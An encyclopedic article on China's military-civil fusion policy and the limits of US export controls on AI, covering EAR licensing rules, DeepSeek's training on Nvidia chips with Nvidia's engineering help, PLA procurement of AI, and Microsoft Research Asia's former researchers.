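# Military-civil fusion and the transfer of American AI to China: export controls, licensing and enforcement gaps

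## Military-civil fusion and how US export controls work

Military-civil fusion (Chinese: *junmin ronghe*), also called civil-military fusion, is a Chinese Communist Party policy that joins the country's civilian and military technology bases. Its stated goal is to turn the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, into a world-class military. To achieve this, the party wants the PLA to draw on civilian companies, laboratories and universities as well as the state arms industry. Artificial intelligence (AI) has been a particular focus.

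American companies, universities and investors have worked with civilian partners in China for decades. US law permits most of that work but restricts what may go to the Chinese military. Military-civil fusion complicates that restriction. If a civilian partner can pass on what it receives, the restriction's effectiveness depends on how much the exporter knows about what happens afterwards. The main US instrument is the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces them.

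### Origins and working of the policy

China modelled its arms industry on the Soviet Union's, in which state-owned factories developed and built the equipment the government ordered. In the 1980s, as the economy opened, the government converted many military factories to civilian production, but little commercial innovation reached the military. Hu Jintao, then vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission (the body that commands the PLA), was using the phrase "military-civil fusion" by the end of the 1990s. Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in 2015, and in January 2017 created a central commission to plan and carry it out. Xi heads that commission himself, according to *Weapons, Technology, and Export Controls*, a chapter of the 2023 report by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress. Xi also dismantled the General Armaments Department,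 the PLA's notoriously corrupt procurement arm.

Military-civil fusion is largely a response to weaknesses in China's defence industry. State-owned defence corporations held monopolies and obstructed private competitors, while pricing and contracting rules were out of date. Chinese analysts had studied how the Pentagon works with private industry, including through its Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency and Defense Innovation Unit, and saw how much the US military gained from companies such as SpaceX, Amazon and Microsoft. The strategy is partly an attempt to obtain the same benefit under a different political system.

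Military-civil fusion works through several channels. The most direct is procurement, in which PLA units publish tenders and private companies with the necessary security and quality certificates can bid. Private firms and civilian universities now appear in PLA purchasing records among the winners of AI contracts. Another channel is joint laboratories, such as the one for command-and-control technology that the search company Baidu set up in 2018 with an institute of China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned defence conglomerate. Central and provincial governments also run investment funds for companies whose products have military uses, and defence agencies pay for research at civilian universities.

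Chinese law adds legal duties to these inducements. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work, and the National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 lets the state requisition civilian resources once it has ordered a mobilisation. Both laws are narrower than some foreign accounts suggest, and neither requires a software company to give its code to the PLA in ordinary times. But a company that received such a request would have few means of refusing it.

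### The defence research institutions

The same few Chinese institutions keep appearing where American AI has turned up in Chinese military research. The Academy of Military Science, in Beijing, is the PLA's highest research institute and answers to the Central Military Commission. It dealt mainly with strategy and doctrine until a 2017 reorganisation brought technical institutes under it, including one that works on AI and unmanned systems. The National University of Defense Technology, in Changsha, is the PLA's main university for science and engineering, and its researchers built the Tianhe supercomputers.

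The universities known as the "Seven Sons of National Defence" are harder to classify. They are Beihang University, Beijing Institute of Technology, Harbin Engineering University, Harbin Institute of Technology, Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, Nanjing University of Science and Technology, and Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an. All seven belong to the civilian Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. They enrol civilian students, publish in international journals and have long had foreign partners, but they also do a great deal of weapons research and send many of their graduates to the defence industry. An American scientist who writes a paper with a colleague at Beihang cannot tell from the affiliation alone whether that colleague has no connection to the military or will work next on a project for the PLA.

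### How far the policy reaches

The extent to which military-civil fusion binds ordinary Chinese companies and laboratories is in dispute. US officials have often written as though it bound all of them. In May 2020 President Trump issued a proclamation that barred certain Chinese graduate students and researchers from the United States and defined military-civil fusion as action to "acquire and divert foreign technologies" for the PLA. On this view, a laboratory's intentions hardly matter, because the party can require it to share its work. Emily Weinstein, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, warned in 2021 against underestimating the effort and noted that Beijing can press companies for information and help far harder than Washington can. The defence writer Christian Brose attributes part of the PLA's improvement in the 2010s to relative success in joining the military and civilian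 sectors.

In a 2021 study for the Center for a New American Security, Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai argued that the American definition of military-civil fusion no longer matched the policy. They said it described Chinese acquisition of foreign technology in general, which would continue with or without military-civil fusion. They saw the strategy as an attempt to fix failings in procurement and research, and its scale as a sign of how serious those failings were. Richard Bitzinger, a specialist on Asian arms industries, also expected legal, regulatory and cultural obstacles to make it slow and expensive. Some of the resistance comes from inside the state. Defence conglomerates with protected markets have little reason to welcome private competitors, and corruption has helped keep contracts with state firms even where alternatives existed. Private companies with customers abroad also have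 reason to avoid military work, because a known PLA contract exposes them to American sanctions.

The findings of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission partly support both sides. The commission judged that military-civil fusion had made rapid progress in defence AI by building on commercial advances, but it also described a defence industry dominated by state monopolies and plagued by inefficiency.

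Part of the disagreement comes from conflating two claims. The first is that the Chinese state could obtain a civilian firm's technology if it wanted it badly enough, which sceptics do not really deny. The second is that civilian firms as a class serve the PLA, for which the evidence is much weaker. Some firms sell to the armed forces willingly, many apparently do not, and public examples of outright compulsion are hard to find. A US official deciding on an export, however, has to judge one particular buyer rather than the average firm, usually from abroad and with little information.

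In *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, an Oxford master's thesis, Kot (2025) calls this problem "dual-use distinguishability", meaning how easily one state can tell another's military uses of a technology from its civilian uses. Kot argues that this depends on the technology itself, on how far private firms are subordinate to the state, and on how closely the civilian and military industries are interwoven. As either of the last two increases, it becomes harder for an outsider to rule out military use. Military-civil fusion can therefore alarm Washington even where it fails to deliver anything useful to the PLA, because foreign governments react to the blurred line between civilian and military.

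### The four licensing questions

The statute behind the EAR is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. As Cremean (2025), in *AI Export Controls*, explains, it is one of three parallel regimes. The State Department controls weapons under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the Treasury runs financial sanctions, and the Commerce Department, through BIS, covers commercial items that someone could turn to military use. AI falls mostly under the last of these. (Recent US documents may say "super intelligence" where older ones say AI: President Trump signed Executive Order 14434 on 29 September 2026, directing agencies to make the change in non-statutory documents, and Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that for now the new term has the same meaning as the statutory definition of AI. Agencies still use both, as Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand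 causes confusion among federal agencies*, found.)

The first question about an export is whether the item is "subject to the EAR", meaning that the Export Administration Regulations cover it. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, as it stood in August 2026, includes everything located in the United States and everything of US origin, wherever it is. It also includes some foreign-made products. A product can be covered because of how much controlled American content it contains. The threshold is 25 percent of the product's value for most destinations, including China, but any amount is enough for certain chipmaking equipment. A product can also be covered because its maker used particular American technology, software or production equipment. An item that is subject to the EAR does not necessarily need a licence, and an older BIS guide described the share of exports that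 do as "relatively small".

A licence is BIS's permission for a transaction that the rules would otherwise forbid. According to BIS (2020), whether an exporter needs one depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, and what they will use it for.

The exporter first looks for the item on the Commerce Control List, where each entry has a classification number and one or more reasons for control. Items that are subject to the EAR but not on the list are classified as EAR99, which includes most consumer goods. The exporter then compares the reasons for control with a chart of countries. These two steps depend only on the item's technical characteristics and its destination, so two exporters sending the same product to the same country should get the same result.

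An export that needs no licence because of the item or destination may still need one because of the buyer or the intended use. Suppose a robotics company in Shenzhen places an order with an American supplier. If the order is for the most powerful AI chips, the supplier needs a licence because of the item and the destination, whoever the buyer is. Office printers don't need a licence on those grounds, but the supplier will usually need one if the company is on the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign organisations to which exports require special permission (how the list should treat their subsidiaries is disputed). The supplier will also need a licence if it knows that the printers are for a missile programme.

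The Code of Federal Regulations (2019) also lists a fifth kind of fact, the parties' other activities, such as financing or arranging contracts for a weapons project. This fifth kind matters mainly for people, as discussed below.

Under the EAR, "knows" includes being aware of a high probability, and an exporter cannot escape liability by ignoring obvious signs. But the signs have to exist, and a university laboratory that does civilian work this year and takes a defence grant next year may show none at the time of sale. Even if the supplier asks for a written statement of end use and the laboratory signs it honestly, the statement can still turn out to be wrong.

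According to Kot, American policy since the 1990s had been to approve dual-use exports to China for civilian purposes and to deny those that would directly and significantly strengthen its military. That policy depended on knowing who would use an export and for what purpose. As officials lost confidence that they could know this, they relied more on what the item was and where it was going. The clearest example is the controls of 7 October 2022, which restricted advanced chips and chipmaking equipment for China as a whole. The military rationale is disputed. Kot also quotes analysts who saw an attempt to hold back China's economy, though Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, denied that the United States was seeking to decouple from China. The thesis rests on a single case, as Kot acknowledges, and cannot show that the blurred line between civilian and military users, rather than general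 rivalry, drove the change. Still, a country-wide rule is what one would expect from a government that no longer trusts its ability to tell buyers apart.

### Exports, reexports and transfers

Under the BIS definitions, an export is an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States in any manner, which includes emailing a controlled chip design to Beijing as well as mailing a box of chips. A reexport is a shipment or transmission from one foreign country to another, such as when a distributor in Singapore resells American servers to China. A transfer (in-country) is a change in the end user or end use of an item within a single foreign country.

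The in-country transfer is the category closest to military-civil fusion. If a civilian institute in Hefei lawfully buys an American workstation and later gives it to the National University of Defense Technology, the workstation has not crossed a border, but its end user has changed, and the new user may need a licence where the old one did not. BIS's *Guidance on reexports, exports from abroad, and transfers (in-country) of U.S.-origin items* (2015) states that an American item stays under the EAR however many times its owners resell it, so the controls still legally apply to the workstation at the military university. They are hard to enforce there. BIS officers may carry out checks abroad after a shipment, but the regulations direct them to act consistently with the host country's laws to the extent possible, and the Chinese government has no evident interest in helping them find PLA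 users.

A deemed export occurs when someone in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person who is also in the country. The law treats the release as an export to that person's home country. "Release" covers letting the person inspect an item in a way that reveals the technology, as well as discussing the technology aloud or in writing. BIS's *Deemed Exports* lists universities and high-technology research institutions among the typical holders of licences for such releases. American citizens, permanent residents and certain protected individuals, including refugees, are exempt.

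### Ideas, code, model access and people

These definitions cover much more than ordinary shipments, but they still require an identifiable thing to pass from one party to another, and much of what is valuable in AI is not transferred that way.

The EAR control "technology", which roughly means the information needed to develop, produce or use an item. They do not apply to information outside that definition, to anything its owner has published without restriction, or, under a separate exclusion, to the results of fundamental research intended for publication. Because AI researchers have traditionally published their methods, BIS has never been able to control a large part of the field's knowledge.

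An American company that privately sends controlled source code to an engineer in Shanghai may need a licence, but if it posts the same code on a public website, where that engineer, the Academy of Military Science and everyone else can download it, the code generally ceases to be subject to the EAR. The exemption for published code exists because BIS cannot usefully restrict what anyone can read, and because restrictions on publication would raise serious free-speech objections in the United States. BIS still controls some published encryption software, as well as files posted online that are ready to load into a machine tool to produce a firearm. The government can therefore exclude particular kinds of code from the exemption when it considers the danger great enough.

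Another gap is that the deemed-export rule covers source code, the text that programmers write, but not object code, the version that a computer runs. A company in California may therefore give a foreign visitor the finished program without making a deemed export, though it may need a licence before showing the visitor how the program works.

Access to a hosted model fits the definition of an export even less well. When a user in China sends a question to an AI model on a server in Virginia, the model's weights, the trained numbers that determine its behaviour, stay on that server. Nobody ships or transmits the model or reveals its source code. The answer crosses the border, but it is controlled only if it contains controlled technology. A PLA engineer could get months of useful programming help this way without anything resembling an export of the model.

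BIS has adapted some of its rules to the internet. Handing over a password or decryption key requires the same authorisation as transferring the technology it protects, if the person handing it over knows that an unauthorised release will follow. Storing unclassified technology on a foreign server is not an export if the owner has encrypted it end to end to the required standard and has not deliberately stored it in China or another restricted country. Both provisions deal with files that someone might open and copy, not with the remote use of a system that stays where it is.

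The Control List also focuses on physical goods. Cremean found in 2025 that the United States had been slow to add AI to the list, that existing controls fell mainly on hardware, and that software controls were narrow and confined to niche, closed models. In Cremean's view, broader software controls would mostly be ineffective, and agencies had declined to impose them for that reason. Hardware is easier to control because a chip has a measurable speed and a serial number, and buying one does not give the buyer the means to copy it.

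Skilled people are perhaps the hardest to control. The deemed-export rule is based on a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency. A doctoral student from Nanjing on a student visa may need a licence before seeing a controlled design, while a colleague from the same city who holds a US green card does not. If a third colleague, also born in Nanjing, has since become a permanent resident of Canada, releasing the design to them counts as an export to Canada. Citizenship and residency do not indicate where any of them will be working in five years. General skill in training models, learned from published methods and long practice, is not controlled technology, and people can take it anywhere.

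The fifth kind of fact concerns American citizens and residents, who face some limits on what they do for others. Wherever they live, they may need a licence to support nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons projects or certain military-intelligence users, and since 2022 also for some work on advanced chip production in China. An American engineer who joins an ordinary Chinese software company and brings only experience generally needs no licence. Investors also bring know-how. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission observed that technical expertise, managerial skill and business contacts often accompany foreign capital into Chinese firms, where the US government has little ability to see who later benefits from them.

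## DeepSeek: US chips, US engineers and Chinese military buyers

The hedge-fund manager Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, in 2023. In December 2024 it released DeepSeek-V3, a large language model (a system that produces text and computer code). In January 2025 it released R1, which added training in step-by-step reasoning to V3 and came close to the best American models of the time. Both are open-weight models, meaning anyone can download their trained parameters and run them.

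DeepSeek trained V3 on chips from Nvidia, the Californian company that designs most of the world's AI chips, and Nvidia's engineers gave DeepSeek technical help. At the time, DeepSeek was on no US blacklist and looked like an ordinary commercial laboratory. PLA units have since asked suppliers for systems built on its models.

### The chips and the training run

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips. Nvidia made the H800 in response to the October 2022 controls, which required a licence for chips that combined very fast calculation with very fast links to other chips. It took its best chip of the time, the H100, and cut the speed of the links from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second, but left its speed at AI calculations unchanged. *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military* (Nellis, 2026) reports that Nvidia designed the H800 for the Chinese market and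 sold it there before the 2023 controls. BIS issued those controls in October 2023 and closed the gap by dropping the test of link speed.

DeepSeek could therefore have bought its H800s lawfully until the autumn of 2023, and it needed no new American licence to keep using them. A new shipment in 2024 would have required one, whoever the buyer was. According to NDTV's *DeepSeek Aids China's Military And Evaded Export Controls*, the company also has H100s that it obtained after the United States banned their sale to China. Nvidia responded in 2025 that its review had found lawfully acquired H800s, not H100s.

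The slower links matter because V3 is too large to fit on one chip. The chips must constantly exchange results, and a chip waiting for data sits idle. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* of December 2024 describes how DeepSeek's engineers scheduled the work so that the chips calculated and exchanged data at the same time. They also stored many numbers in 8 bits instead of the usual 16, which reduced the memory and traffic that each calculation needed. The full training took 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 57 days on 2,048 chips. Earlier that year, Meta had reported about 30.8 million chip-hours on H100s for its largest Llama 3.1 model.

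### What Nvidia's engineers did

The evidence that Nvidia helped DeepSeek comes from a letter published by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2026). The committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican, sent it to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 28 January 2026. The committee had asked Nvidia for records of its dealings with DeepSeek and received documents covering the company's activities in 2024. According to Moolenaar, they show that Nvidia's technology development staff helped DeepSeek achieve "major training efficiency gains". He argued that this help in effect let DeepSeek get near-frontier performance from chips that American policy had meant to be too weak for it.

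Nvidia was therefore giving engineering advice on how to get more performance from existing chips. Chip designers routinely give large customers this kind of support, because customers whose software runs well are likely to buy more chips. Nvidia described the relationship's purpose similarly, as promoting the AI "ecosystem flywheel" and improving its own products.

It is harder to establish how much the advice contributed. Moolenaar quoted two passages from Nvidia's records. One credits the gains to an "optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware", and the other gives the figure of 2.788 million hours. Both wordings also appear in DeepSeek's technical report, describing its own work, so Nvidia's staff may have copied them. The quotations confirm that people at Nvidia knew of the result and were pleased with it, but not which improvements came from Nvidia and which DeepSeek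 would have made alone. Moolenaar called the support "extensive", but also wrote that Nvidia had treated DeepSeek as a legitimate partner deserving "standard technical support".

The letter also covers two activities that have less to do with training, since both involve a model DeepSeek had already finished. Nvidia proposed to offer DeepSeek's model to its business customers as a ready-to-run package, and it used R1 to write some of the low-level code that runs on Nvidia's chips.

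In its reply, which Nellis quotes, Nvidia did not deny helping DeepSeek. It said that China has "more than enough domestic chips for all of its military applications" and that it would make no sense for the Chinese military to depend on American technology. Moolenaar accepted that nothing public had linked DeepSeek to the military when Nvidia helped it, and he did not accuse Nvidia of breaking the law. He argued that if the world's most valuable company could not tell where its help would end up, the Commerce Department should not trust exporters' assurances about their buyers, including those required by the department's new rule on sales of Nvidia's H200 chip.

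### The official claims and DeepSeek's legal status

The US government made its most direct accusation in June 2025, seven months before the letter. A senior State Department official, whom Reuters did not name, said that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations and would probably continue to do so. The official also said DeepSeek had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to obtain restricted chips. According to TVB News' *US official* (2025), DeepSeek appears more than 150 times in PLA procurement records.

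Those mentions are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because DeepSeek publishes its models and a PLA unit can ask a contractor to install one without DeepSeek's involvement or knowledge. The official anticipated this objection, saying that the effort went "above and beyond open-source access", as Capital Brief's *US accuses DeepSeek of aiding China’s military, evading export controls* reported. If that is right, DeepSeek is a willing military supplier, but the procurement records do not establish it. The claim that DeepSeek took part rests largely on the word of this official, who is anonymous and may have had access to intelligence.

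The government has not added DeepSeek to the Entity List since the accusation. The Straits Times' *US holds off blacklisting China’s DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* (2026) reported in June that an interagency committee had approved DeepSeek for the list in 2025, along with the memory-chip maker CXMT and other companies. BIS had not published the additions, and two people familiar with the matter said the administration was trying to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing. Exporters have no duty to act on such an approval until BIS publishes it.

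BIS blacklisted seven companies in November 2026, but DeepSeek was not among them. Eastland and Diaz, in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*, name the Singapore company Megaspeed and a Singapore unit of Alibaba, and describe the other five as entities across Southeast Asia. Avcıoğlu (2026), in *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD to list*, also does not include DeepSeek among the leading AI companies identified on the Section 1260H list, the Pentagon's separate list of Chinese military companies.

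### Who wins the PLA's AI contracts

The best public evidence on how the PLA buys AI comes from its procurement notices. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), McFaul, Bresnick and Chou of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) examined 2,857 notices of AI-related contract awards from January 2023 to December 2024.

The study searched a larger body of military procurement documents for Chinese keywords such as "neural network" and "swarm", then classified each candidate twice, once by checking the project's title against a longer set of keywords and once with an OpenAI language model given the study's definition of an AI-related notice. If the two methods disagreed, a person read the document and decided. The definition is broad. It excludes medical systems but includes data processing, autonomous vehicles and hardware that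 might run AI, so an "AI contract" in the study may be for a drone or for data labelling.

The notices name 1,560 winning organisations. McFaul and colleagues credited subsidiaries' contracts to their parent companies, then studied the 338 organisations that had won at least two contracts. They sorted these into state-owned enterprises, research institutions and "nontraditional vendors", which are companies that report no state ownership. The table gives their results. The averages exclude contracts whose notices omit the value.

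| Type of supplier | Organisations (of 338) | Total stated value | Average contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned enterprises | 40 (12%) | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Research institutions | 55 (16%) | $43.4 million | $161,438 |
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 (72%) | $100.8 million | $170,048 |

Nontraditional vendors, two-thirds of them founded after 2010, won 764 contracts, more than either of the other groups. But state firms won much more money, and 11 of the 15 organisations with the most contracts were state firms or research institutions with defence ties. China Electronics Technology Group, the state conglomerate that set up a joint laboratory with Baidu, won 90 contracts, and the Seven Sons universities won 114 between them. iFlytek Digital was the only nontraditional vendor to win at least 20. It is a speech-technology company with close ties to iFlytek, which has been on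 the Entity List since 2019.

How far military-civil fusion reaches is disputed. These figures show that many companies outside the state sector sell to the PLA, apparently by choice, since they bid for the work. They don't show that Chinese technology companies in general do so, because the study starts from military suppliers and doesn't count the companies that stayed away from military work. McFaul and colleagues also say it is unclear whether the fusion policy caused the pattern.

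The nontraditional vendor category is based on what companies report about themselves, and some of them almost certainly have ties to the state that they do not disclose. Even a company that lists no state owner on its website may have received public money. For example, Sichuan Tengden, which supplied the PLA Rocket Force with a combat drone, received large investments from two regional governments.

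The data also exclude classified contracts and lack a set of notices from the first four months of 2023. The contracts with stated values total $535.5 million over two years, a tiny part of Chinese military spending. An award notice identifies the winner but does not confirm delivery, and it rarely shows whether the product contains American technology. For American exporters, the most troubling finding may be that the great majority of the nontraditional vendors and research institutions were under no US sanctions, so a supplier that relied only on sanctions lists would have cleared most of them.

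### What the PLA has asked for

Requests for proposals invite bids by describing what the buyer wants, whereas awards identify the seller. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, reviewed more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Many had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests that the PLA was trying out ideas and did not expect all of them to succeed. The requests do not show whether the PLA adopted any of the resulting systems. The researchers no longer cite individual requests, partly because the PLA has taken them offline, so other scholars cannot easily check their interpretations.

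Some of these requests were for DeepSeek's models. McFaul and Bresnick's follow-up article, *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (April 2026), gives later examples from three years of procurement documents. In August 2025 a PLA unit asked for a DeepSeek-based system to translate documents, extract information, analyse flight paths and compare images. Another document called for a DeepSeek-enabled system to command a group of unmanned vehicles. A military unit in Anhui wanted a training ground for cyber operations that would work with DeepSeek and other large models and offer "intelligent attack" functions. Another request was for a DeepSeek model to use with propaganda and "psychological attack" systems.

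Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* also reported in October 2025 that dozens of procurement documents from the previous six months had explicitly called for tools based on DeepSeek's models, and that defence companies had won contracts to develop AI tools for the armed forces. This fits the way open-weight models usually reach customers. A contractor downloads the model and builds a product around it, so DeepSeek need not sign anything or receive any money.

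The PLA has also asked for American chips directly. In May 2025 one of its research laboratories requested sixteen H100s to model how objects appear to electromagnetic and infrared sensors. It could not lawfully buy the chips without a US licence. The laboratory planned to use Alibaba's Qwen-32B and a model it called DeepSeek-70B, probably the version of R1 that DeepSeek built on Meta's Llama. A July 2024 request was for time on a supercomputer, from a supplier able to provide Nvidia's V100 or A100 chips. McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of requests for American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026, but say they cannot estimate how much of it the PLA uses. Many of the documents also required domestic technology.

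These requests weaken Nvidia's claim that the Chinese military has no reason to want its products. So does a 2026 report by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission. According to AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026), the commission found that the PLA was seeking Nvidia's chips while Chinese processors still lagged behind American ones. The business-intelligence firm WireScreen found about 500 instances between 2019 and 2025 in which Chinese military units sought Nvidia products, according to Thubron's *China's military obtained Nvidia chips despite US export controls, report claims*. Nvidia replied that a few dozen second-hand chips could not power advanced military AI. This is a better argument, since many records of this kind concern a single server with eight chips or a little rented computing time.

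That reply is reasonable for training a model like V3, which took 2,048 chips. Running a finished model takes far fewer, and one eight-chip server can easily handle a model with 70 billion parameters. Once DeepSeek had trained and published its model, a military laboratory could adapt it with equipment small enough to buy through a reseller.

### From request to use

A request for a product is only the first stage of procurement, and there is less evidence for each later stage. The Wire China's *Nvidia’s China Partners and the PLA* (2026) found that at least 23 Chinese companies that Nvidia lists as partners had won bids since 2022 to supply blacklisted organisations with military ties. One of the buyers was a PLA unit. Some tenders specified Nvidia chips, but the records did not show that every deal included them or that any goods were delivered. Nvidia said that companies in its partner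 network do not necessarily receive products from it.

There is less evidence of completed purchases. AsiaOne's *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026) reported in November that a university on the US export blacklist had bought H200s the month before. A purchase is stronger evidence than a request, but it doesn't show what the university did with the chips.

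Moolenaar's letter cites reports that PLA institutions have deployed DeepSeek's models in military hospitals and in units that plan for defence mobilisation, both of which are support work. The combat-related examples, such as command of unmanned vehicles, come from requests, and it is not publicly known whether any of those systems works or is in service. It seems fairly safe to conclude that the PLA uses DeepSeek's models for some purposes and wants them for many more, but there is no public proof that a weapon in the field depends on one.

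It is also unclear how much the United States contributed to any military use of DeepSeek's models. DeepSeek used American chips and had some help from Nvidia's engineers. American companies also accuse it of distillation, or training its models on the outputs of theirs. But the PLA could have asked for another Chinese model, and in some of its requests it did.

### The rule on military end use

Section 744.21 of the EAR seems the most obviously relevant rule. It requires a licence to send China any item on an attached list if the exporter knows at the time that the item is wholly or partly for a military end use or end user. The list includes many commercial chips and computers, as well as some software and technology. More advanced items, such as the H100, need a licence for China anyway.

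Military end users include the armed forces, the national police and any other organisation whose activities are meant to support military end uses. A military end use means building an item into weapons or other equipment on the US military control lists, or helping to develop, produce, operate or maintain such equipment. Because the PLA is a military end user, an exporter needs a licence to send it listed items even for office work. A private company that sells office software to the PLA does not necessarily become a military end user itself, but one that develops control software for combat drones probably does.

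BIS publishes a list of Chinese military end users, but it is incomplete, so an exporter must still consider what it knows about a buyer that is not listed. As elsewhere in the EAR, awareness of a high probability that the buyer is a military end user is enough to count as knowledge. BIS can also require a licence for a particular export, whatever the exporter knows, by sending it an is-informed letter.

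The rule would probably have required nothing of a company selling chips to DeepSeek in 2023. DeepSeek was then an unlisted AI laboratory backed by a hedge fund, and no public evidence connected it with the PLA. If Nvidia or a distributor sold it H800s that year, later military interest in its models would not make the sale unlawful, because the rule depends on what the exporter knew when it shipped the chips.

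The engineering help of 2024 falls even further outside the rule, which controls items and does not cover services as such. If Nvidia's engineers sent DeepSeek unpublished technical information about a chip, they may have exported technology and would have had to check whether it needed a licence. Suggestions about how DeepSeek should arrange its own training code might contain no controlled technology. Even if they contained some, section 744.21 would have required knowledge of a military purpose.

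The rule also did not cover the last step, from DeepSeek to the PLA. DeepSeek would have needed a licence to give its H800s to a PLA unit, because that would have been an in-country transfer. But publishing a model does not transfer any chips, and in 2024 no American rule treated a Chinese model as American merely because its maker had trained it on American hardware.

Moolenaar came close to arguing that military-civil fusion itself supplies the missing knowledge when he wrote that chip sales to apparently non-military buyers in China "will inevitably result in a violation" of the military restrictions. If that were literally true, every exporter would be aware of a high probability of military use in every sale, and section 744.21 would amount to a ban on selling any listed item to China without a licence. BIS has not applied the rule that way, and the CSET data do not support his claim,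 since they do not show what share of Chinese companies work for the PLA. His point is more persuasive as an argument for controlling the most powerful chips by country.

### The rule on support by US persons

Section 744.6, which limits what Americans may do for others, looks better suited to engineering help. It applies to "US persons", who include individuals, companies organised under American law and those companies' foreign branches. They need a licence to provide "support", which includes performing any contract, service or employment that they know may assist a listed activity. Advice on training a model can be support even if no controlled item changes hands.

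Apart from certain weapons projects and some advanced chip production, section 744.6 restricts US persons' support only for military-intelligence end uses and end users. These end users are the intelligence and reconnaissance organisations of the armed forces, such as the Intelligence Bureau of China's Joint Staff Department, and do not include ordinary PLA logistics or infantry units. An American engineer who knowingly helped an ordinary unit with an AI model might therefore fall outside section 744.6, although the State Department's separate controls on defence services could apply if the work concerned weapons or military training. In July 2024 BIS proposed to extend section 744.6 to support for a wider range of military users, and to apply the military end-user rule for China to everything subject to the EAR. Neither change was in force when Nvidia was helping DeepSeek.

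Nvidia's help would have needed a licence under section 744.6 only if the company had known that the help might assist one of the listed activities. Nothing in Moolenaar's letter suggests that it knew. A separate rule bars American companies from servicing items that they know were exported in violation of the rules, but Nvidia maintains that DeepSeek's H800s were lawful.

In a May 2025 policy statement, BIS warned that US persons may need a licence for support that they know will help train an AI model for a company headquartered in China, if the model is for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The statement clarified an existing duty for AI companies but kept the knowledge test and the narrow list of purposes.

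Nvidia would be in a different position if it offered the same help today, because its lawyers would have to ask whether the State Department official's accusation, the procurement studies and Moolenaar's letter show a high probability of a prohibited use. The answer would still be uncertain, because most of the published requests come from military units that are not obviously intelligence organisations, and DeepSeek may have no contract with any of them. BIS could settle part of the question by adding DeepSeek to the Entity List. Nvidia would then need a licence to send it any chip, software or technology that is subject to the EAR. But the Entity List also applies to transfers of items, so advice that contained no controlled technology could still be lawful.

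## Microsoft Research Asia: an American AI laboratory in Beijing

Microsoft opened Microsoft Research Asia in Beijing in 1998. The laboratory's researchers have published some of the most widely used work in AI, and many former staff now hold senior posts in Chinese companies and universities. Unlike Nvidia, which helped DeepSeek as a supplier, Microsoft employs the Chinese researchers itself. Their knowledge reaches other Chinese organisations when they publish, work with outsiders or change jobs.

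### The laboratory and its research

Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, chose the Taiwanese-born AI researcher Kai-Fu Lee to set up the laboratory, which Gates saw as a way to reach China's "deep pool of intellectual talent". tech4sn's copy of the New York Times report *Microsoft Debates What to Do With A.I. Lab in China* (2024) put the laboratory's staff at about 200. Microsoft said in 2018 that it had spent more than $1 billion on research and development across China, not just at the laboratory, over the previous decade.

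The laboratory is next to Tsinghua University and has always done both academic research and work for Microsoft's products. MacroPolo's *Who Benefits From American AI Research in China?* (2019), by the China analyst Matt Sheehan, credits the laboratory with contributing to Windows, Xbox graphics and software for typing Chinese characters.

Its best-known result is ResNet, a 2015 method for training neural networks with many more layers. Before ResNet, adding layers beyond a certain depth made networks harder to train and less accurate, although extra layers should make them more capable. In ResNet, each small group of layers computes a correction and adds it to its input, so the group can pass the input on almost unchanged when no correction is useful. The team won two major image-recognition contests with the method and put the paper online straight away. Microsoft's competitors soon adopted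 it, and Google's DeepMind used it in AlphaGo Zero, the system that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. By July 2019 other researchers had cited the paper more than 25,000 times, more than any other paper of the previous five years in any field.

### Students and alumni

ResNet's four authors were staff or interns at the laboratory, and all later left. Kaiming He joined Facebook in California. Shaoqing Ren co-founded Momenta, a Chinese self-driving company. Xiangyu Zhang and Jian Sun went to Megvii, a Beijing facial-recognition company, where Sun became chief scientist. BIS put Megvii on the Entity List in 2019 over surveillance in Xinjiang. Megvii could have read the paper without hiring anyone, but hiring two of its authors also gave the company people who knew how to produce more research like it.

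Many others took similar routes. By 2019 the alumni included Alibaba's chief technology officer, Baidu's president and the head of technology strategy at ByteDance, which owns TikTok. Chinese journalists have compared the laboratory to the Whampoa Academy, the military school that trained commanders for both sides of China's civil war. A survey by The Wire China, a business magazine, covered 52 senior figures in Chinese AI, 16 of whom had worked for Microsoft in China or the United States. Eight of the 22 companies that employed people in the survey were under US sanctions (The Washington Times, 2025). Wang Zhongyuan, another former member of the laboratory, heads the state-controlled Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence.

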